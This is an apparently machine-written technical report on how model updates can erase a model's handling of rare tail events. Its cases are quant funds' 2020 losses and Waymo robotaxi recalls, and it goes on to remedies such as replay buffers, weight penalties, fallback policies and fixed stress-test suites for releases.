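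Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares that move exactly with the index, so their beta is 1. The fund wants to gain or lose only as much as $50 of the index would, so it should bet $50 against the index. Before a crash, its model estimates beta at 0.7, so the fund bets only $20. When the index falls by 20%, the fund loses $16 instead of $10. The crash then pushes the estimate up to 1.6. With $100 of shares again, the fund now bets $110 against the index, and when the index rises by 20%, it loses $2 instead of gaining $10.

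The Institutional Equities fund's returns look similar. It fell by 14% in the first quarter, less than the S&P 500's loss of almost 20%. It ended the year down 19%, so it must have lost about another 6% between April and December, while the index gained 47%. Most of the gap between the fund and the index opened after the crash had entered the data, which fits overreaction to a recent shock at least as well as forgetting.

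Renaissance does not say in any of the letters Bloomberg quotes that its models had lost what they learned from earlier crises. In September it wrote that models trained on historical data could be expected to behave abnormally in such an abnormal year, which suggests that the conditions were new to them. In December it added that, under its own model, such bad results were "not shocking" over a track record as long as the firm's, which amounts to attributing them to bad luck. Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) quotes an investment chief at Wells Fargo who complained that quantitative funds rely on data from periods unlike the present. That complaint describes nearly the opposite of forgetting, since the problem would be that old data has too much influence.

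Forgetting could still explain part of the loss in March. If the beta models gave most weight to recent calm months, they might have underestimated how closely shares move together in a crash. But a model that also gave weight to older crashes could have underestimated this too, in what was then the fastest bear market on record. An investigator would need to know how the models weighted past data, and whether an earlier version would have hedged better, to determine whether forgetting contributed.

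Other funds' results don't settle the matter either, because the funds differ in what they trade as well as in how they train their models. By the end of October, one Two Sigma fund had lost 23%, another had gained 5%, and D.E. Shaw's Oculus fund had gained 23%. Any loss that a quantitative fund has reported since then is also hard to interpret, because a monthly return doesn't show what the previous version of the fund's model would have earned.

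### A software release and stopped school buses

The closest public match to forgetting by a driving model is a recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. It described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

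A car would slow down or stop for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, as the law requires. But the software also had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. If the software classified the car as a possible obstruction, the car set off again while the bus was still signalling.

The feature predated the release of 20 August 2025, but according to Waymo the fault "only manifested" with that release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes wrongly judged that the car was blocking a bus. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November.

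By Waymo's account, an update removed an ability, but it is less clear how reliable that ability had been. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents with the city's school buses since May, so at least one apparently came before the August release. Waymo's engineers began their analysis because the rate of such incidents had increased, which also implies that some had happened before.

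The August fault may not explain all the later incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident that prompted the federal investigation. A car came out of a side street, passed in front of a bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. This doesn't obviously match the August fault, in which a car waits and then sets off too early. By 5 December, the school districts in Austin and Atlanta had counted 26 incidents between them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August fault, but not every incident leads to a citation, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

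There is no public evidence that missing data caused the fault. Waymo mentions only a changed prediction method, which could have caused the fault whatever data it was trained on. Missing data could still be the cause, because most American schools close for the summer, and logs from the weeks before 20 August would contain few stopped school buses. If Waymo trained or tuned the new method mainly on those logs, it could have become worse at predicting what such buses would do.

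The correction also suggests a problem other than forgetting, in which an old feature and a new prediction method work well separately but fail together. Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus. More recordings of buses might have improved the predictions, but they would not have changed that priority.

### Incidents after the correction

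Cars continued to pass school buses after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives federal accident investigators' preliminary findings on one case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The human assistant made the mistake, but from the outside the violation looked like the earlier ones.

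In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

Waymo told The Independent that it was working with the Austin school district to collect data on different light patterns. If gaps in that data contributed to the incidents, the software may never have learned those patterns, rather than learned and then forgotten them. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman counted at least two failed attempts at a fix. Without results for each software version, nobody outside the company can tell whether those attempts failed from the start or worked until a later update.

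### A power cut that overwhelmed the fleet's helpers

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars added to the traffic jams. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came in at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

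The procedure had worked during smaller power cuts, and Waymo names no update that changed it. The failure seems to have come from the number of cars requesting help at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour. The wait stays short if 2,000 requests arrive each hour, but if 3,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. The fleet would then block the streets even if every car behaved as it had in the smaller power cuts.

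According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Remote staff might have had to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed either problem.

### Floods and roadworks

The fault relates to updates differently in Waymo's other recalls than in the school-bus case. The table adds three NHTSA *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports*: 25E-034 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026).

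| Fault | Software affected | Role of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | Versions before 7 November 2024 | A new release removed the fault |
| Passing stopped school buses | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | A new release introduced the fault |
| Entering flooded roads | March 2022 to April 2026 | Waymo names no release as the origin |
| Entering motorway roadworks | March 2022 to May 2026 | Waymo names no release as the origin |

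The long periods in the last two rows suggest that the software never learned to handle these situations reliably. They don't prove it, because Waymo defined both recalls by what the cars can do, such as driving on motorways without a driver. A 2024 version might have handled a flood or a closed lane better than the 2026 one.

On faster roads, a car that detected deep water might slow down but not stop. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off those roads when flooding was likely. This makes sense for safety, but it could start the avoidance loop described earlier, because cars that never approach a flood won't record one. If Waymo trains later versions mainly on its newest logs, it will need to add flood data from other sources.

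The roadworks case is harder to classify. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo updated all its driverless cars by the end of June and let them return to motorways. On 5 November three of its cars entered another closure near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways because the incidents had recurred despite the corrections.

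The June update may never have worked for closures like the one near Burlingame, or it may have worked until a later release undid it, which would be a possible case of forgetting. Waymo could find out by running both versions several times on a recording of the November closure.

Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November. One covers closed motorway lanes. The other follows a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car lost track of the officer during a single encounter, not after an update, so the collision is not an example of forgetting caused by updates.

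### Why the public record is thin

Developers don't normally publish pass-to-fail cases, so the public doesn't hear about regressions caught before release. If a regression reaches the road, a recall filing may describe the dangerous behaviour without explaining how it arose. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in its NHTSA recall filings on school buses, floods and roadworks. The school-bus filing gives some explanation elsewhere but doesn't describe the training data.

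Funds have even less reason to disclose such failures, since the details of a trading model are valuable to competitors. Renaissance's explanation became public only because Bloomberg saw letters meant for the firm's clients.

Correct behaviour is also poorly documented. If an older version slows down for a person beside a broken-down car, there is no incident to report. If a later version fails in the same situation, outsiders have no record that the older one could handle it.

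A tail event may not occur under both versions at all. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, and the August release was in broad use for about seven weeks before the correction began. That gives roughly 14 million miles. If an event happens on average once in 100 million miles, a fleet would meet it about 0.14 times per version. Assuming that events are independent, the probability that two successive versions each meet it at least once is

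$$\left(1-e^{-0.14}\right)^2\approx 1.7\%.$$

For an event that happens once in 10 million miles, the probability is about 57%. But one success under the old version and one failure under the new one would be weak evidence of forgetting, because the scenes would differ and chance could explain the result.

School buses are common enough to avoid this problem, which helps explain why Waymo noticed the August fault within weeks. That speed is a poor guide to how quickly a company would notice that its cars had forgotten a rare event.

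### What evidence would settle a case

In its letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA demanded much of the necessary evidence from Waymo:

- the exact software version involved in each incident
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- every relevant change since March 2020, with the reason and the versions before and after it
- all relevant tests and simulations, with their results

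The number of encounters matters because the August release came out around the time schools reopen, when cars encounter more school buses. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 2 buses in 10,000 encounters during the summer and 12 in 60,000 during the autumn. Incidents have risen sixfold, but the failure rate is still 0.02%, so the update made no measurable difference. If the 12 autumn incidents came from only 10,000 encounters, the rate would also have risen sixfold, to 0.12%, and the update would be a plausible cause.

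Even complete answers to NHTSA's letter might not establish that forgetting occurred. NHTSA didn't specifically ask what data Waymo had used to train each version, or require it to run old and new versions on the same recordings. Waymo would also have to repeat the update with the older school-bus recordings included to tell whether the cause was missing data, the changed prediction method or the order of priorities.

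For Renaissance, the equivalent evidence would be the models saved before and after each update, the data used to fit each one, and a record of the hedges they recommended. The firm could start from a version saved before the calm years and run the four-version test described earlier on prices from January to June 2020. To test for overreaction, it could exclude March 2020 prices from the beta estimates and see whether the model still hedged too much in April.

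## Replay buffers, full retraining and fixed fallbacks

If an updated model forgets a rare event because its training data no longer includes examples of it, the most direct remedy is to restore the old recordings to that data. Replay does this by mixing stored examples into every later update.

Each stored example pairs an input, such as the positions of everything around a car, with the right answer. At every training step, the developer draws one batch from the new logs and another from the replay buffer, and the model takes a single gradient step on the combined loss

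$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\mu L_{\text{replay}}.$$

The stored examples then have a share of $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the total. Li and colleagues used a loss weight of 0.25 for the replay runs in ContinualDrive, which by this formula gives a share of 20%. The store held at most 3,072 samples, and replay increased the number of samples the planners processed by only 19%.

In the earlier two-input example, training on routine data alone left the tail prediction wrong by 0.6. If the tail case has any positive share in the loss, training eventually reaches weights that give both right answers. The share determines how long this takes, and how wrong the tail prediction becomes in the meantime. With a step size of 0.1:

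| Share of the tail case in the loss | Largest tail error during training | Steps for the slowest error to shrink by about two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (its natural frequency) | 0.60 | 1.6 million |
| 1% | 0.58 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 160 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 160 |

At a share of 90%, the model learns the new routine answer more slowly than the tail case. At 1%, a candidate saved after 100 steps has almost no routine error but is still wrong by 0.56 on the tail case, so a developer who stops training when the routine error levels off would release it too early.

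Mixing the batches also works better than alternating between old and new data. Evron and colleagues describe sequential training in linear models as a series of projections, in which training on each task moves the weights to the nearest point that fits that task. If the developer alternates between training fully on routine logs and training fully on the tail case, the tail error after successive routine blocks is 0.6, 0.22 and 0.08. Tail error is highest just after the model has trained on the newest logs, which is when a developer would normally release it.

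Some models can't fit both cases. Suppose a camera produces identical inputs for a person and a reflective post at night, and the right answer is 1 (brake fully) for the person and 0 for the post. With squared error, the model's answer for both settles at the person's share in the loss. If that share is 10%, the car brakes at a tenth of full strength for both, which is too weak for the person and unnecessary for the post. A better sensor would help more than any change to the replay share. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that much larger networks can learn new data without forgetting if they have enough capacity and the loss includes past data. How much they forget in practice also depends on dataset size and on the learning rates before and during the update.

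### Why a random store misses tail events

Many replay methods fill the buffer by reservoir sampling, including the one that Lin, Lu and colleagues tested on motion forecasting. The first $B$ samples all go into the buffer. After that, when the $k$-th sample of the stream arrives, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to $k$. If the number is at most $B$, the new sample replaces the stored sample in that position. After $N$ samples, each has the same chance, $B/N$, of being in the buffer. The method works even if $N$ is unknown in advance.

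The buffer is therefore a fair sample of everything the fleet has logged, which is the wrong kind of sample for tail events. If an event has frequency $p$, the buffer contains $Bp$ examples of it on average. With 10,000 places and a frequency of 1 in 100,000, that is 0.1 examples, and the chance of having none is

$$e^{-0.1}\approx 90\%.$$

A fleet that has logged a hundred times as many scenes has recorded a hundred times as many breakdowns, but the buffer still holds only 0.1 breakdowns on average. The buffer would need to hold about 300,000 scenes to have a 95% chance of including at least one breakdown.

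Reservoir sampling also becomes less likely to store each new sample as more data arrives. Kobayashi (2026), in *Improvements to dark experience replay and reservoir sampling*, points out that the buffer gradually stops storing data for new skills. After ten million samples, a buffer of 10,000 stores a new recording with a probability of 0.1%, whether it shows an empty road or the first person the fleet has recorded on a hard shoulder.

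Even a breakdown that gets into the buffer has little effect on training. If the buffer contributes 20% of the loss and holds 10,000 examples, one example contributes 0.002%, only twice the breakdown's natural frequency.

### Choosing what to keep and replay

A balanced buffer gives every category the same number of places. With 100 categories, a buffer of 10,000 has 100 places for each, enough to keep every recording of a breakdown if breakdowns have their own category. If they are filed under "motorway at night", they compete for those 100 places with thousands of recordings of empty roads. Categories in real datasets can also be misleading, as the group names in ContinualDrive were.

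A protected buffer holds recordings chosen by a person and never overwrites them. The danger buffer for game-playing agents works this way, and the fixed weight on stressed observations in margin rules follows the same principle. If 50 protected recordings have a combined share of 10%, each has 0.2%, or 200 times the natural frequency of the event. A protected buffer is the simplest design for tail events, but the best direct evidence for it comes from the small games. None of the driving experiments described earlier reserved places for severe cases.

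Prioritised replay selects which examples to repeat based on the model's errors. To prevent forgetting, the priority should depend on how much the error has risen since the deployed checkpoint, because otherwise cases that the model never handled well take up most of the training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses such a signal for the continued training of language models. It compares the loss on stored text with the original model's loss and replays more when the gap grows. The method substantially reduced forgetting compared with training without replay, even when the stored text was only a stand-in for the data from which the model had learned its original skills. However, it responds only to forgetting that raises the loss on the stored examples. If the signal is an average over 10,000 examples, and the loss on one breakdown rises from 1 to 4, the signal rises by only 0.0003, so a developer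 would have to track rare cases separately.

Dark experience replay also stores the output $z$ that the model gave when it saved the example, and penalises later departures from it:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\mu L_{\text{replay}}+\nu\,\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the current output. An old output can contain more information than the right answer alone. For example, a planner's scores for several possible paths show that changing lanes was nearly as good as braking and continuing at full speed was far worse. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that matching the old model's outputs led to the least forgetting, though replaying the text itself did almost as well.

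Stored outputs can also be wrong, because the model had barely learned the case when they were saved or because conditions have changed since. Kobayashi therefore corrects old outputs during training and replays inconsistent examples less often. He also links several buffers in a chain, from fastest-changing to slowest, and deletes inconsistent examples as they move along it. He reports steady improvements in regression, classification and reinforcement learning, including simulated robot tasks. This deletion seems risky for tail events. If the current model has begun to forget the breakdown, its output will disagree with the stored one, and a filter that relies on this disagreement could discard the recording when it is most useful for training. It would be safer to exempt protected cases from the filter and recompute their outputs with the deployed checkpoint before each update.

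If recordings are scarce, a developer can generate more. In *Lifelong Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Framework Based on Generative Replay*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to produce vehicle trajectories like those from earlier locations, and report consistent predictions over five tasks. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, data generated by the model itself eliminated forgetting. But a generator that faithfully reproduces its training data will produce a breakdown only once in 100,000 scenes, so it has the same problem as a random buffer unless the developer can request breakdowns specifically.

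Simulation can expand one rare event into a set of training scenes. *DRARL* (2025) starts from robotaxi disengagements, moments when the automated system gives up control, many of which happen only once. The method looks for the cause of each one and trains the driving policy in simulated scenes with the same cause. On real cases from a robotaxi, the retrained policy handled both the original scenes and similar ones. The method leaves out disengagements that the driving policy didn't cause, since training on those would change behaviour that was already right. It was designed to repair failures, but the same expansion could be applied to a scene that the deployed checkpoint handles well.

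### What replay can damage

If a few recordings fill a large share of each batch, the model sees each one extremely often. In a run of 32,420 steps, the length Li and colleagues used, giving three recordings six places per batch would show the model each one about 65,000 times. It may then learn to brake for a particular car under a particular bridge and fail when the person stands a metre further out. The developer can check for this by keeping one recording out of the buffer, but that leaves only two of the three for training. Simulated variations help if they change the details that vary on real roads and keep the ones that make braking necessary.

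Replay also preserves answers that have become wrong, and more so when replayed examples make up a larger share of the training data. A trading model that replays many days on which a central bank defended its currency would keep betting on that defense after the bank had abandoned it. The developer can keep these inputs and replace the answers, provided someone knows which answers are now correct.

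As with the danger classifier for game-playing agents, replay also gives the model a false impression of how often disasters happen. Suppose a network estimates the probability $q$ that a scene is a tail event, after training in which such events had a share $\rho$ instead of their real frequency $p$. If the replayed cases are otherwise typical and the network fits its training data well, the real probability $P$ follows from

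$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-\rho)}{(1-p)\,\rho}.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100,000 and $\rho$ at 10%, an output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.009%, and an output of 99.99% to about 47%. A bond-trading firm that skipped this correction would greatly overestimate the chance of a funding squeeze and hold too few bonds in ordinary years.

For a car, the exaggeration can be deliberate. Raising the share of tail events from 1 in 100,000 to 10% has the same effect on the model as counting each error on a tail event about 11,000 times. This may be reasonable when the error could kill someone, but then the share should reflect a judgement of how much worse that error is than an ordinary one, rather than what fits conveniently into a batch.

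Researchers often cite limited storage as the reason for small buffers, and both Bao and colleagues and Lin, Lu and colleagues mention the limited resources of vehicles. A company that retrains in a data centre can easily store a few hundred recordings of tail events. Privacy may be a tighter limit, because recordings of crashes and breakdowns can show identifiable people, and the company may have to delete them after a certain time. A planner needs only the positions and speeds of the people involved, so the company can keep those and delete the video, but a network that works on camera images needs the video itself.

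### Retraining on all the data

A developer who has kept all the logs can train a new model on them in random order. This removes the effect of training on the latest logs last and avoids having to choose what goes into a buffer. But the tail event still appears at its natural frequency, so the correction is as slow as in the first row of the table above. Full retraining protects common skills much better than rare ones unless the developer also gives the rare cases more weight.

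Full retraining also takes a lot of computation. With ten years of equally sized monthly logs, it processes 120 times as much data per pass as an update on the latest month, while replay with equal halves of old and new data processes twice as much. A model trained from scratch can also, by chance alone, fail some cases that the old one passed, as the experiment with two identically trained image classifiers showed.

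More old data can also slow new learning. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that as the buffer grows towards the full set of past data, image classifiers forget much less but learn new tasks less well, because the new data have less influence. The bottom of the table shows a similar trade-off, as a 90% share for the old case delays the new routine answer.

The order of tasks can still matter when a developer keeps all the data but adds new tasks one at a time. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses this procedure mathematically and finds that learning tasks with a stronger signal first makes the weaker ones easier to learn and can help prevent forgetting. A reaction learned from three recordings presumably has a weak signal, so it would be better to add it after the common skills, or to train on everything at once.

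### Protecting old behaviour without replay

Several methods limit what an update can change, so the developer doesn't have to replay old data each time. Elastic weight consolidation, the weight penalty in two of the trading experiments, adds a cost for moving each weight $w_i$ away from its old value:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The importance $F_i$ is the average squared gradient for that weight over the old data, so tail events barely affect it. A weight with a squared gradient of 1 in breakdowns and 0 everywhere else gets an importance of 0.00001. A weight with a squared gradient of 0.01 in every routine scene gets 1,000 times as much protection. The developer can instead calculate the importances on tail recordings alone, which must be available once but need not be kept. A strong penalty also holds back new learning, a weakness that Bao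 and colleagues note in earlier work.

In the two-input example, gradient projection replaces the routine step along $x_n$ with a step along $x_n-0.6\,x_r$, which leaves the tail prediction unchanged. Each projected step changes the routine prediction by $1-c^2$, or 64%, as much as an unprojected step would. With an overlap of $c=0.95$, this falls to about 10%, so routine learning becomes very slow when the tail case closely resembles the routine one.

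The method protects only the directions it has recorded. Li and colleagues calculated these from up to 1,024 samples per group and kept the strongest, stopping at 90% of the total strength or 16 directions per layer and side of the adapter, whichever came first. A direction that matters in one scene out of 100,000 would almost certainly not be among them. But the recorded directions took up less than 80 kilobytes per planner, so a developer could add a few from recordings of rare events with little extra storage and then delete the recordings.

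Adapters and LoRA leave the original weights unchanged, so a developer can recover the deployed checkpoint exactly by removing the added parts. This makes a bad update easy to undo but doesn't prevent one, and Diffusion Planner collapsed even with adapters. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, but in the driving experiments it didn't reliably forget less.

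A firm can also keep separate models for separate conditions, an approach that did best in the market-making simulation. If nobody retrains the crisis model, it can't forget the crisis, but the selector that chooses between models still has to recognise a crisis in time. If the firm keeps updating the selector on calm data, the selector can forget what a crisis looks like and then never choose the crisis model.

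### Falling back on a fixed policy

The simplest fallback is a frozen safety layer that can override the updated model, such as an emergency-braking rule or a limit on a trading model's positions. Updates to the model don't change this layer, but it covers only the dangers its designers foresaw. For example, a rule that brakes for objects in the car's path won't brake for a person standing just beside the lane.

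Another approach keeps a complete baseline policy in service and uses the new one only where it is probably better. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, let a learned policy take over from a rule-based one only when the rules seemed to be struggling and confidence in the learned policy was high. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, make the comparison explicit. They train $n$ value networks on different random resamples of the same data, and each network $i$ estimates the future reward $Q_i$ of both policies' actions in the current scene $s$. The car uses the new policy only if

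$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[Q_i(s,\pi_{\text{new}}(s))>Q_i(s,\pi_{\text{base}}(s))\bigr]>p_{\text{thres}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With ten networks and a threshold of 0.8, at least nine have to favour the new policy. Its average estimated reward must also be at least as high as the baseline's, and the training data must contain enough similar scenes. In a simulated left turn across traffic, Zhou and colleagues report that the combination outperformed the baseline even when the learned policy was poorly trained.

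The best-known result in this line of work comes from *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper claims that more training never reduces performance, and that the system performs at least as well as the default policy at every stage. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

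These rules depend on value estimates that come from the same data as the policy, so they detect novelty better than forgetting. Suppose the new logs contain thousands of barriers and no breakdowns, and a person at night produces nearly the same input as a barrier. All ten networks have learned that passing at full speed is harmless, and the check for similar scenes finds many, so the car follows the new policy with high confidence. If the data contain just one breakdown, about 63% of the resampled sets will include it, and the networks may disagree enough to trigger the fallback.

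The baseline also has to handle the tail event. If a rule-based policy never slowed for people on the hard shoulder, matching it would be no protection. To guard against forgetting, a developer could use the deployed checkpoint as the baseline and keep the value networks from before the update.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, apply the comparison to each update as a whole. They first record 39 simulated drives under the current policy, then use a third to train a candidate and the rest to test it. To estimate how the candidate would have scored, they weight each test drive by how much more or less likely the candidate is than the current policy to take the recorded actions. They resample these estimates 2,000 times to get a lower bound at 90% confidence, and adopt the candidate only if this bound is above the current policy's score. In simulated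 emergencies, the final policy earned 45% more reward than a standard learning method when a truck cut in, and 108% more when the car ahead braked hard.

Because the test uses average reward, it can approve a candidate that has forgotten a rare event. If the event occurs once in 1,000 drives, 26 test drives have a 97% chance of containing none. The recordings also can't show a collision that the current policy never risks, however the researchers weight them. Nor does 90% confidence per update guarantee steady improvement over many updates. If a developer tests 20 candidates that are no better than the current policy, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one will pass with a probability of

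$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

Learned danger signals can also trigger the fallback. SAGE, Hu and colleagues' driving agent, includes a predicted danger signal in its learning target and hands control to an expert when that signal exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when the agent's predictions of its surroundings become less accurate, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar conditions. The agent then learns from the takeover. After training, its collision rate was 13.2% across 100 unseen simulated scenarios designed to be dangerous, compared with 43.8% for a standard agent.

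But the experts in the route and Waymo-based tests were separately trained policies. In the route test, each route's expert had already trained on that route. A company has no such expert for a tail event it has never recorded. The danger signal also comes from a network that keeps learning from the agent's experience, so it can fade like any other learned response.

Shared control can reduce the drop in performance when a model moves to a new kind of training. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a driving agent learned first from demonstrations and then by trial and error. At the start of the second stage, its performance fell by 70% without shared control, and by 20% when a confidence estimate determined which policy was in control.

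When an updated trading model recommends buying bonds and a frozen checkpoint from the last crisis recommends selling, a firm that holds no bonds can decline to trade and lose only the possible profit. If the firm already holds the bonds, not trading means keeping the risk. Cars lack a similarly safe fallback, since stopping in a motorway lane can be more dangerous than driving on.

### Whether to freeze the model in service

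The most cautious option is not to update the model. Its developer knows which tests it passed, and those results stay valid as long as the tests still match conditions on the road or in the market. In ContinualDrive, keeping the deployed checkpoint would have been the best policy, since none of the updates measurably improved on it. Regulators and motoring bodies have favoured fixed software in individual cars partly because they can examine it before it goes on the road.

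But a fixed model becomes less accurate as conditions change. In the card-fraud experiment, the static model fell behind those that learned from new payments. Hu and colleagues criticise treating driving policies as static, because such policies adapt poorly to new conditions. They acknowledge that training on more data can introduce regressions, so their argument supports controlled updates rather than frequent ones.

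A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a fleet meets a certain tail event once a year and updates its model four times a year. Each update has a 5% chance of erasing the right reaction, and the developer takes a year to notice. In the long run, this costs about

$$4\times 0.05\times 1=0.2$$

severe collisions a year. Updating is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.2 equally severe collisions a year that a frozen model would have caused on changed roads. If tests before release catch four out of five losses, the figure falls to 0.04. Fewer updates would also reduce the number of chances to forget, although each one would then bring a larger change.

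A model can be updated while the part that handles tail events stays frozen, but that part still receives inputs from the components that change. Suppose a frozen rule brakes when the perception network gives a probability of at least 80% that a person is present. An update makes the network more accurate overall but lowers its confidence scores, and it now gives 70% for the person on the hard shoulder. The car no longer brakes, although the rule has not changed. Waymo says its school-bus fault arose in a similar way.

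Frozen trading rules can fail because the market has changed. Suppose a firm froze a rule years ago that sells when the gap between buying and selling prices reaches 1%. At the time, the normal gap was 0.5% and a squeeze pushed it to 2%. If the normal gap has since fallen to 0.1% and a squeeze now pushes it to only 0.6%, the rule never sells. The firm could set the threshold as a multiple of the past year's average gap, but then the rule would depend on recent data again, and a year of moderately wide gaps could raise the threshold just before a squeeze.

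## Scenario libraries and fixed stress tests

Replay and fallbacks lower the chance that an update erases a rarely used skill, but the developer still has to check whether they worked. One way is to test every new version before release on a fixed stress-test suite, a set of severe cases that stays the same from version to version. The cases usually come from a scenario library, a catalogue of described or recorded situations.

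Running a test suite can reveal that an update has erased the model's reaction to a breakdown, but it doesn't change the model, so the developer then has to restore the reaction or keep the old version.

### The release test step by step

For the driving model in the hard-shoulder example, a release test could go as follows:

1. Before training the update, the developer chooses the severe cases and defines a pass for each. For the breakdown, the car might have to slow down and stay at least two metres from the person.
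2. The developer runs the deployed checkpoint on 30 variations of each case. It passes all 30 breakdowns.
3. The developer runs the updated model on the same variations, in the same version of the simulator. It passes 24 breakdowns.
4. The developer repeats the six pass-to-fail cases several times to see whether the failures persist.
5. The developer blocks the update, retrains the model or releases it.

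Step 2 retests the deployed checkpoint because the simulator may have changed since that checkpoint was tested for its release. If it has, a comparison with the old results would mix changes in the model with changes in the test. In step 4, a single successful repeat proves little, since a model that fails one time in five passes it 80% of the time.

If the developer includes the six failed variations in the retraining data, passing them won't show that the model has regained the skill, because it may have learned only those scenes. The next test needs new variations of the breakdown.

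A company can be right to release the update despite a failure if the old answer is out of date. It can also release the update for limited use, for example only in daylight. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies that test automated driving systems, lists restricted operation as a possible outcome of testing. It found that decisions depend on requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. Two companies could therefore treat the same pass-to-fail case differently.

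If a developer compares each candidate only with the version before it, any loss in one version becomes part of the baseline for the next. In one ContinualDrive run, the last adapter update raised PlanTF's driving score by 0.179 to 0.378, which was still well below the deployed checkpoint's 0.528. A developer can avoid this by keeping a list of all the cases that any released version has passed reliably and testing every candidate on the whole list.

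### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the updated model fails a random variation of the breakdown with probability $p$. It passes $n$ independent variations with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in $n$ runs raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, which is 1.6% for 300 runs.

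The same formula gives the chance that a suite reveals a loss at all:

| Share of variations that the updated model fails | 1 variation tested | 10 tested | 30 tested | 300 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A test suite with only one recording of each event will detect when a model has completely lost a reaction, but will usually miss a reaction that has become unreliable.

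Variations of a single recording are rarely independent. If all 300 show the same person in the same reflective jacket, the model can pass every one because of the jacket. By the formula used earlier for correlated shares, 300 results with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten independent ones. The limit also applies only to the conditions that the developer varied, so 300 passes without rain don't show how the model performs in rain.

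A conventional significance test, which checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain, can make the decision worse. If an update loses $b$ cases and gains none, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance, in either direction, is $2\times 0.5^b$, which is 6% for five losses and 3% for six. A developer who blocks updates only when the result is significant at the 5% level would therefore release a model with five new severe failures. For a tail event, it makes more sense to hold the update until someone has explained each failure.

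But blocking every update that has a new failure can be impractical. Suppose a suite has 200 events with 30 variations each, and any version fails each variation 1% of the time by chance. A harmless update would produce about 60 failures, spread over some 50 events. The developer could instead block an update only if it fails at least four variations of the same event. This rule would block a harmless update about once in 22 releases. It would catch 99% of updates that fail an average of 30% of one event's variations, but only 35% of those that fail an average of 10%.

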